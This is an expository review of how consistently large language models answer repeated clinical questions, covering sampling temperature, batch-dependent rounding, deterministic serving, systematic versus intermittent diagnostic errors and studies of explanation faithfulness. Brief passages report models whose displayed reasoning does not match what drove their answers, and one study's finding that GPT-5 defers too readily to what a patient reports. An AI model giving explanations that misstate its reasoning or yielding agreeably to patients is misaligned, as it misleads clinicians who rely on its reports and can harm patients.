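# Consistency and stability of large language models in repeated clinical use

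## What repeated clinical use asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Clinicians use these models to summarize records, draft notes and look up evidence, and patients use them to ask whether a symptom needs a doctor. Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers agree when the medical facts stay the same. For example, a nurse might enter a description of a breathless patient on Monday, and the model recommends an assessment that day. If a colleague enters the same description on Thursday for another patient in the same state, and the model recommends rest at home and a routine appointment, its advice is inconsistent.

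In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patient questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in early July 2026, and again about ten days later, each time in a new conversation. Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which model or round they came from. The two rounds were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1, which leaves 9, 16 and 23 questions with inconsistent answers. A third of the questions described emergencies, far more than in a real inbox, so the rates do not carry over directly to everyday use. Still, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a person who asks a chatbot for advice receives a single answer rather than its average answer.

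A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given all the text so far, then draws one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The prompt is the input text, which consists of the question, any instructions the surrounding software adds and, in a chat, the earlier turns. A run is one complete pass from prompt to finished answer. Because each token comes from a random draw, two runs on the same prompt can diverge early and produce different answers.

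Many medical products use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that usually comes from another company, and the product's maker may know little about how that company trained it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discusses this arrangement in a briefing for its digital health advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Older medical AI, such as a program that outlines structures on a scan, generally returns the same result for the same input. According to the briefing, makers of generative products may want the output to vary.

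### Four comparisons under one word

"Consistency" covers at least four comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The narrowest form of repeated use is entering identical text again. The FDA's term for agreement between the resulting answers is repeatability, which its January 2025 draft guidance defines as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". The definition comes from measuring instruments, where one operator takes several readings from one patient with one device. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, holding the model, prompt and settings fixed and generating 100 answers to each case.

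How much a disagreement matters is a separate judgment. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports on three chatbots that were each asked 30 questions twice. The two answers differed in a clinically meaningful way on three questions for ChatGPT, four for Gemini and six for ByteDance's Doubao. The study counted outright contradictions separately and found none for ChatGPT, one for Gemini and two for Doubao.

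Two nurses would seldom type the same words about a case, and rewording a case is a harder test than repeating it. The FDA uses "reproducibility" to mean agreement under different conditions that the tester has specified in advance. These conditions are different operators and devices when the test is of an instrument, and they can be different wordings when it is of a language model. The wordings need to be chosen in advance because a tester who picks them after seeing the answers can produce almost any result.

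In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite clinical cases. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more colorful or more hesitant. Physicians and five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the rewrite, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Each model's answer was the majority of three runs, which reduces random variation, so the wording probably accounts for most of the loss. All five models were at least a year old when the study appeared, so the size of the effect may well differ in current systems. Machine-written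 rewrites also may not resemble the way real patients vary.

A conversation adds another difficulty, because every turn lengthens the prompt. A question about allergies at the twentieth turn follows nineteen earlier turns, so the model receives a different input even if the question is worded the same. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested this on a program that simulates a patient. The study reworded the doctor's question at four points in each conversation, from early to late, and put each new version to a fresh copy of the simulated patient with the same conversation history. The scoring compared the two answers with each other and each answer with the patient's documented history.

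For a model to be factually consistent, the medical claims in its answers should agree with each other and with the evidence or record they are based on. Both are necessary because two answers may agree with each other and still contradict the chart.

The remaining comparison is temporal stability, which is whether a system's behavior on fixed inputs stays the same over days, months and software versions. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026) warn that suppliers of commercial models update them without notice. A hospital can therefore end up using a different system without having changed anything itself. For *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked ChatGPT 16 questions about that condition on November 27, 2025, and again four days later. Fourteen answers kept the same accuracy rating, which is mildly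 encouraging, but such a short gap reveals little about stability over months.

It is also hard to distinguish a software change from random variation when a model is tested through a public website. Xiao and colleagues could see the model's name but not its version or settings, so they did not attribute the differences between their two rounds to chance alone. Their July figures mix repeatability with temporal stability in unknown proportions.

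### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether each of 100 patients should go to the emergency department, and it is right on 90% of runs. The errors could be spread across patients and repeated runs in very different ways.

A model that is 90% accurate may make systematic or intermittent errors. If its errors are systematic, it is wrong about the same ten patients in 100 on every run. Any two runs agree completely, so a clinician who asks again to be safe gets the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. If its errors are intermittent, it is wrong on a random tenth of its runs for every patient. Two runs then disagree for about 18 patients in 100 (0.9 × 0.1, doubled because either run may be the wrong one), so asking again exposes some of the mistakes, but nobody can predict which patients will get one. Real models presumably fall in between, with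 some cases they nearly always get wrong and others on which their answers vary.

In the first round of the July experiment, the physicians judged 74.0% of Grok 4.1's answers clinically acceptable, so 39 of the 150 were not. Only 23 questions drew inconsistent answers across the rounds, so at least 16 (39 minus 23) got an unacceptable answer and then, ten days later, another that the physicians counted as consistent with it. Repeating those questions would not have exposed the problem. The same subtraction gives at least 12 such questions for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at least 9 for ChatGPT-5.5.

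A study of agreement alone cannot find such errors. According to the FDA guidance, a precision study, which measures repeatability and reproducibility, does not include the reference standard needed to check the answers. A good score on either accuracy or consistency also does not predict a good score on the other. Shyr and colleagues ran three models on 518 medical licensing questions and 90 rare-disease cases, and found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility. Their models are old now too, but the rewording data from Gourabathina and colleagues show a similar pattern. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the original cases, 91.7%, and lost about 10 points when the patient's description became more colorful. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest starting accuracy of the five models and never lost more than 3.62 points.

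Most published tests run each question once. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out clinical actions, concludes that one run shows whether the agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Strictly, one run shows only whether the agent was right on that run.

### Clinicians vary too

Doctors disagree with each other, so a fair assessment has to hold software to a standard that people could also meet. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, physicians matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 90.5% of decisions about the original cases. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares the ratings that physicians and language models gave to preventive care for two patients, in a longer and a shorter visit. The models' ratings varied less, with a median standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.55, compared with 0.77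 to 1.39 for the physicians. Both groups' ratings varied more for the shorter visit.

Whether that consistency is good depends on what value the ratings stayed close to. The comparison with clinicians is also limited here, partly because, as Shyr and colleagues observe, clinicians can give their reasons and put a disagreement in context (a cardiologist and a geriatrician may weigh the same drug differently, and each can say why), while a language model comes with no rigorous account of its own variability.

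The larger difference, I would argue on behalf of the skeptic, is independence.

If two physicians each miss a diagnosis one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in a hundred, which is why second opinions work. The actual benefit is smaller because physicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. Two runs of one model share all their training and parameters, so a second run doesn't help catch a systematic error.

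A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues often learn to watch for it. When a thousand clinics use the same model, a systematic error affects every patient whose presentation triggers it, and a supplier's update can introduce a new error at every clinic in the same week. A correction also reaches every clinic, which retraining a workforce cannot achieve, but somebody has to notice the error first.

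### How far the tools have spread, and which of them are devices

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice and 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The headline figure of 81% combines these two groups, although people often repeat it as the share of physicians who use AI. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. The figure was 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. Yost and colleagues caution that such totals cover many kinds of AI, including documentation and scheduling tools.

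Patients' use of AI is harder to measure. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 29% had never had a patient mention it.

Whether any of this software is a medical device depends on its intended use, not on the technology inside. US law counts a product as a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intent from what the maker claims, how the product works and how it reaches the market. Software that gives a patient a specific diagnosis is a device, while a program that only handles a hospital's administration is likely not. Some products, such as reminders for people with chronic illness, may meet the definition, but the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for them because the risk is low. A foundation model is usually not a device,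 though a product built on it can be.

Congress also exempted some decision support software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. One criterion is that it may not analyze medical images or signals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another firm, Katten, summarizes two more: the software should suggest options rather than issue definitive diagnoses, and clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

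Variable output makes it hard to keep a product on one side of these lines. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, gives the example of a product that summarizes a patient's visit. If the product adds a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, it is diagnosing rather than summarizing, and it may do so on one run and not the next. The agency asked for comments on such problems. After the paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If that is right, the language models in the AMA's figures reached clinics without the FDA reviewing them as devices.

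## Why identical inputs can produce different answers

The most obvious reason two runs differ is that the model draws each token at random. Turning off this randomness removes much of the variation, but not all. Some remains because the arithmetic on a shared server depends on how busy the server is, and the model often receives text the user never typed.

### From scores to a chosen word

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature controls how far apart the probabilities lie. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write the probability of token i as

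pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where yᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens.

Suppose a model has written "The most likely diagnosis is" about a breathless patient and can continue only with pneumonia, which has a score of 2.0, or pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), which has a score of 1.0. For simplicity, each diagnosis is treated as one token, though real ones usually take several. At temperature 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the model draws embolism 2.72 / 10.11 of the time, or about 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4.0 and 2.0. The weights become 54.6 and 7.39, and the model draws embolism about 12% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it draws embolism about once in 22,000 runs.

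At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

Temperature affects a model's answers less when its top choice is much more probable than the alternatives. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) counted a model as consistent on a multiple-choice question if it gave the same choice at least nine times out of ten. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, met that standard on 53% of general knowledge questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 98% to 94% over the same range, presumably because its top choice was usually much more probable than the others.

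Free-text answers have more room to vary than short factual ones. Before testing its clinical agents, *Same Patient, Different Order* ran three short clinical prompts 20 times each on two small models. With random sampling, the two open-ended prompts, about treatment and the most urgent action, produced 14 to 20 different texts. The third prompt, which asked for one laboratory value from a note, produced one text from one model and three from the other.

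### One draw can settle the rationale

Each drawn token is added to the prompt, so all later scores depend on it. In the example above, a run that draws "pulmonary embolism" will probably stress the sudden onset and the recent long flight, and recommend a scan of the lung arteries. A run that draws "pneumonia" from the same note will more likely stress the fever and the crackles in the chest, and recommend antibiotics. Both explanations can read well, and a clinician who sees only the second cannot tell that the first had a 27% chance of appearing instead.

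A model that reasons at length before answering can reconsider an early choice, but it may not. The random token choice that changes the answer may also occur in the middle of the reasoning, which many products hide.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly two outputs diverge after their first difference. They ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server handling other requests, and compared the outputs token by token. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. A rounding difference caused that mismatch, but a random draw has the same effect on the text that follows. Two texts can give the same advice in different words, so a token count overstates the clinical disagreement.

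### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Identical prompts can produce different answers even under greedy decoding, which should prevent this because it involves no random draw. In 2024, Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on some tasks differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and longer outputs were less stable. When its prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same choice in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of them.

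The models that Atil and colleagues tested are long out of date, and because outside companies hosted them, the researchers could only guess at why identical inputs produced different answers. But Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, which suggests that the variation came from the way servers run models.

The underlying problem is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A token's score comes from very long sums, and many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits.

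Rounding would not make answers vary if the additions always happened in the same order. The order can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software picks the fastest way to divide up the sums for the current batch size, and a different division means a different order of addition. A nurse's question can therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though the other users' text is not used to compute the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that a common explanation, that the order depends on which of the parallel cores in a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result every time. A computation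 is called batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch.

In the post's main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant code, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

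Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a token only where the top two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported one such change in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 hardware and batch configurations. A small reasoning model was affected most, and its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. That is roughly three problems, so the test is noisy, but the length of the model's answers also varied by thousands of tokens. Using a 32-bit format nearly eliminated the differences but took about twice the memory and running time.

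Near-ties are uncommon but hard to avoid in a long answer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. The typical gap was between 4 and 19, on the scale where the two diagnoses above were 1.0 apart. The gap was under 0.1 at about 1% of positions, which would be around ten positions in a 1,000-token answer. Moving to a different type of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. Greedy text differed between at least two of the three GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the benchmark.

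Most of these changes do not alter the conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, keeping everything else the same. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33 (2.5% of the total). Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so comparing the three scores would not have revealed the changed answers. Triage decisions near the line between "today" and "this week" may well change more easily than answers to school problems, which have one right answer, but this is a guess.

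*Same Patient, Different Order* shows that language models can repeat themselves exactly on clinical prompts. The study ran its three prompts with greedy decoding on a single local GPU that handled one request at a time. It made 20 calls for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and decoding setting, and within each combination all 20 texts were identical. When the study sent other requests to the server at the same time, the texts varied in four of the 12 combinations. On the prompt about a deteriorating patient, the three versions recommended the same urgent action but named different types of shock as the cause. A team following the first instruction would have done the same thing each time, but its next steps might have differed, since fluids that help in one type of shock can harm in another.

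### What deterministic serving costs in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, each now have a mode that fixes the order of addition. This mode also works with random sampling if the operator fixes the seed, so identical output does not require temperature 0.

The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In the Thinking Machines Lab demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 at first and 42 after some tuning, which was still about 62% longer than normal. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, reported a 34% slowdown for SGLang's version. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token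 as the standard settings, with some of the worst results on overloaded servers.

The slowdown also affects users who did not ask for determinism. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

Researchers have found methods that slow the server less. Gond and colleagues let the server run at full speed, recheck the tokens of selected requests in a fixed order, and roll back to the last match if the check fails. More than half of their requests needed no rollback. This method suits a server where only a few requests must be repeatable, such as those a hospital wants to audit. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed size and reports that this is faster than rechecking when all requests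 must be repeatable. Xin and colleagues built Detent, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. However, Detent must be tuned for the expected traffic. In one test, settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic took more than four times as long as the right ones.

A hospital that runs its own open-weight model could use the built-in modes today, with some caution. In late November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta and listed the models its developers had checked. A clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet generally cannot change how the server adds numbers, so it depends on what the supplier offers.

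Even then, Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware arrangement and settings. Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of addition in most of the computation across three generations of GPU. In 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the output still differed on only one problem, and its final answer was the same. Neither approach ensures that a new version of the model will give the same outputs as the old one, or shows whether determinism helps patients.

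### Inputs the user does not see

A clinician who types the same question twice may not send the model the same prompt both times, because the system prompt (the instructions a product adds to the question) can change without anyone editing it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts produced differences that looked like hardware effects but came only from the new date, so they had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

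Retrieval has a similar effect on a larger scale. A product that looks up guidelines before answering adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so a newly indexed article or a small change in ranking gives the model different evidence. Tools also make answers depend on the state of outside systems. An agent that checks a patient's potassium at nine and again at noon may find a new result, in which case a different answer is correct. Its query may also time out, and it may then answer without the result.

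Services can also route questions among several models, for example by sending those that look simple to a cheaper one, so identical questions may reach different models under one product name. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models in part because commercial services may use caching or retrieval that outsiders cannot see. Caching can cause variation, but it can also hide it, because a stored answer is the same each time the service returns it.

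Fixing the order of arithmetic does not prevent variation caused by changes in the prompt or the model. *Vosti* (2026), a study of how to verify deterministic serving, points out that the serving software can also cause variation, because code that always adds in the same order can still produce different results if a scheduler or cache passes it a different input. A fair test of repeatability requires a record of the complete prompt, including retrieved passages and tool results, and of which model answered.

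Some reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), a software engineering study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of them. The study therefore ran the model three times on the same task to see how much its output varied. The success rate was close to 96% on every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

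## Reasoning errors that repeat and reasoning errors that come and go

Random draws and rounding explain why a model's answer can change, but not why it is wrong. How often it is wrong depends on which answer the model scores highest, and by how much. Suppose the breathless patient from the previous section has a clot in the lung, and the model runs at temperature 1. If pneumonia scores 5 points higher than the clot, the model answers "clot" about once in 150 runs, so almost everyone with that description gets the same wrong diagnosis. If pneumonia leads by only 0.2, the model answers "clot" on 45% of runs, and two identical patients can get different diagnoses.

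When a model gives a wrong answer a much higher probability than any other, the cause is often a shortcut, an association learned in training that outweighs the details of the case. Shortcuts are hard to spot in testing because they usually give the right answer. If a certain drug causes the cough in most patients who cough while taking it, a model that always names the drug will score well but consistently get the exceptions wrong. A wrong answer is more likely to have only a small lead when the clues are few or conflicting, because several lines of reasoning are then about equally probable.

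### A cough that began before the drug

Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, wrote a short case in which a familiar association leads to an impossible answer. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) includes the prompt and the results. The prompt tells the model to act as a lung specialist and identify what triggered a patient's cough, asking questions until it is confident. The patient, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain, started coughing two months ago. At a routine checkup, she forgets to mention the cough, learns that she has high blood pressure and gets a prescription for enalapril.

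Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. It cannot have caused the woman's cough, because she was already coughing when she got the prescription.

In September 2025 Farag gave the case to eight models. All eight named enalapril as the cause of the patient's cough, and none asked a question first. Some advised stopping the drug, which would leave her blood pressure untreated and the cough unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Pro named enalapril even though it also wrote that the cough began "before she ever took the first dose", which rules out the drug.

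Farag tested 13 models in March 2026. Eleven were wrong every time, a systematic error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. Grok 4.20, which runs several copies of itself and has them debate, made an intermittent error, with some of its 40 runs right and others wrong. Farag found that it succeeded when one copy checked the timeline before the debate ended. Polevikov puts the success rate at 97.5% for debates longer than 33 seconds and 2.5% for shorter ones, but he does not say how many debates were in each group, so the overall rate is unclear. The extra time may not have caused the success, since debates that turn to the timeline may take longer.

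Farag's own answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn. The prompt includes too little about the patient's other symptoms to establish this, since asthma also causes coughing. But it does rule out enalapril, which is enough to count the eleven models as wrong. One case by one physician cannot show how often such errors happen in a clinic.

All three models tested in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) made a similar error in a hospital case. The patient had come in with a diagnosis of heart failure, but the level of BNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. The models kept the admission diagnosis and did not use the fall as evidence that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid. In an obstetric case,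 all three failed to say that labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, is usually unsuitable for people with asthma. Checking one of these models against another would have missed both errors.

### Explanations that do not account for the answer

Many products show reasons beside the answer. A clinician can catch a shortcut by reading them only if the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that the reasons shown are the ones that produced the answer.

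Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested faithfulness on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their six models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. None was among the strongest models of 2026. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, and gave its reasoning, a list of three to five key clinical concepts and one of five options. In a separate test, the researchers removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again after each removal. They call the result the causal faithfulness score:

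score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

In the worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The model had to choose what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the heart, the face and the parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. Removing either the facial features or the mother's substance use left the answer unchanged. Removing the heart defect changed the answer to a sign of a blocked intestine, and removing either DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroid glands also changed it.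 Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

Most scores were much lower. On average, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when the researchers removed them. Correct answers had a mean score of 0.212, compared with 0.398 for incorrect ones. Across all 900 combinations of model and question, the score also tended to fall as answer consistency rose (correlation −0.466, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning.

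That may be true of some models, but the experiment gives only weak support for it. In the newborn case, the heart defect alone points strongly to DiGeorge syndrome, so a good pediatrician who never heard about the cleft palate might well give the same answer. The palate is still a good reason for the diagnosis when it is present. Suppose a model weighs five clues equally, all five favor the same diagnosis, and three would be enough to settle it. Removing any one clue leaves four, so the answer stays the same and the score is zero, even though the model used every clue.

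Easy questions tend to have this kind of redundancy. They also tend to produce correct and consistent answers, so easiness alone could explain why low scores accompany such answers. The data fit this explanation, because scores rose with difficulty. Bolla and colleagues classed 102 of the 150 questions as easy and 23 as hard, and MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. To tell whether low scores reflect bad reasoning or easy questions, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions, or remove several related clues at once. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant cues and propose the second approach for future work.

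Answers also change between runs even when nothing is removed, and the score does not account for this. The study's consistency figures roughly indicate how much of each score could be due to chance.

| Model | Runs that differed from the model's usual answer, nothing removed | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 8% | 33% |
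| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the removal queries also ran at temperature 0.7, chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but only a small part of MedGemma's. Chance would also contribute to the negative correlation, because a model that answers a question inconsistently will sometimes change its answer whatever the researchers remove. The newborn case may be an example. DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If they removed nothing, both changed answers were ordinary variation, and the score should have been lower.

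The study's finding about agreement between models needs a similar correction. Across all 15 pairs, two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8% (the concepts on both lists as a share of all the concepts on either). MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%. Bolla and colleagues warn that models can agree on an answer without sharing any reasoning behind it. However, each model's lists from different runs overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so lists from two models differed about as much as lists from the same model. Part of the low overlap may also come from wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and "heart defect" in another.

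GPT-4o-mini gave its usual answer on 92% of runs, but the reasons it listed for that answer were seldom the same twice. This is a practical problem for anyone who checks answers by reading the explanation. Even if much of the difference is in the wording, a clinician who finds one list convincing can't tell much about which reasons will appear in the next run.

### Changing the evidence so that the answer must change

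Redundant clues matter much less if researchers edit the case so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. A model that uses the evidence should then change its answer, however many clues supported the original diagnosis.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases this way from a public dataset of synthetic patients. They chose cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost equal probabilities in the dataset. A language model wrote up each case in the patient's own words, then replaced the details that favored the correct diagnosis with details that favored the rival and left the rest unchanged. The main measure, the bias trap rate, covers only the pairs in which the tested model diagnosed the original case correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model repeated that diagnosis for the edited case, where it was wrong.

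GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. Each of these was paired with a case that had a different correct diagnosis, and GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis in 51.9% of the pairs (the trap rate). It switched to the new correct one in about 29% and gave a third diagnosis in the remaining 19%. The trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's reasoning missed the decisive symptom in more than a third of its errors. Trap rates were especially high for diseases that resemble something more common, such as pulmonary embolism, which can look like anxiety.

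The cases were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary patients. An edited case could also leave too much evidence for the old diagnosis, though four physicians who checked 1,500 pairs found 96.1% of them sound. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three models that screened the edited cases, and Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that at least two of the three approved. It seems that these models can often recognize the right diagnosis when someone proposes it but still fail to reach it themselves.

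Some errors of this kind occur only in some models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictory information to cases, which made GPT-5 abandon nine answers. In five of these cases, three other frontier models stayed correct, so comparing answers with a second model could have exposed the error. The study suggests that training for agreeable conversation makes GPT-5 too ready to accept what a patient reports.

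In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) directly measured how many errors repeat. They wrote 100 questions that pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes the cue irrelevant. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners was born without a brain, so the tempting answer, a brain hemorrhage, is wrong. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. The four best models scored 48% to 52%, and five physicians averaged 66%.

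Kim and colleagues took the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed and sorted each model's results by how often it was right. DeepSeek-R1, the best model on this subset, was right on at least 11 of its 15 runs for nine questions, on at most four runs for eight, and in between for three. Its errors were therefore mostly systematic, at least on this small set. Kim and colleagues also take the pattern as a sign that the questions are sound, because ambiguous questions should produce inconsistent answers. But a question with the wrong official answer would also make a good model appear consistently wrong. Better evidence comes from their manual check of the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed, which found no systematic flaws. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 at the latest, so the scores are outdated.

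Models can also take shortcuts on exam questions, because the options contain clues. When *PersianMedQA* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the four options without the question, the model chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on medical ethics, at 46.8%, where phrases like "informed consent" tend to mark the right option.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the familiar correct option in 100 licensing questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It fell more for the other four: by 26 percentage points for Claude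 3.5 Sonnet, 34 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37 for GPT-4o and 38 for Llama-3.3-70B, which ended at 42.7%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should score about the same on both versions. I think that is mostly fair, but "none of the above" is rarely the right answer on exams, and a model may avoid it just for that reason, as might a student with good medical knowledge and a lot of exam practice. The drop in score therefore combines a medical weakness with an exam habit, and only the medical weakness would matter when treating patients.

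### Which failures newer models have overcome

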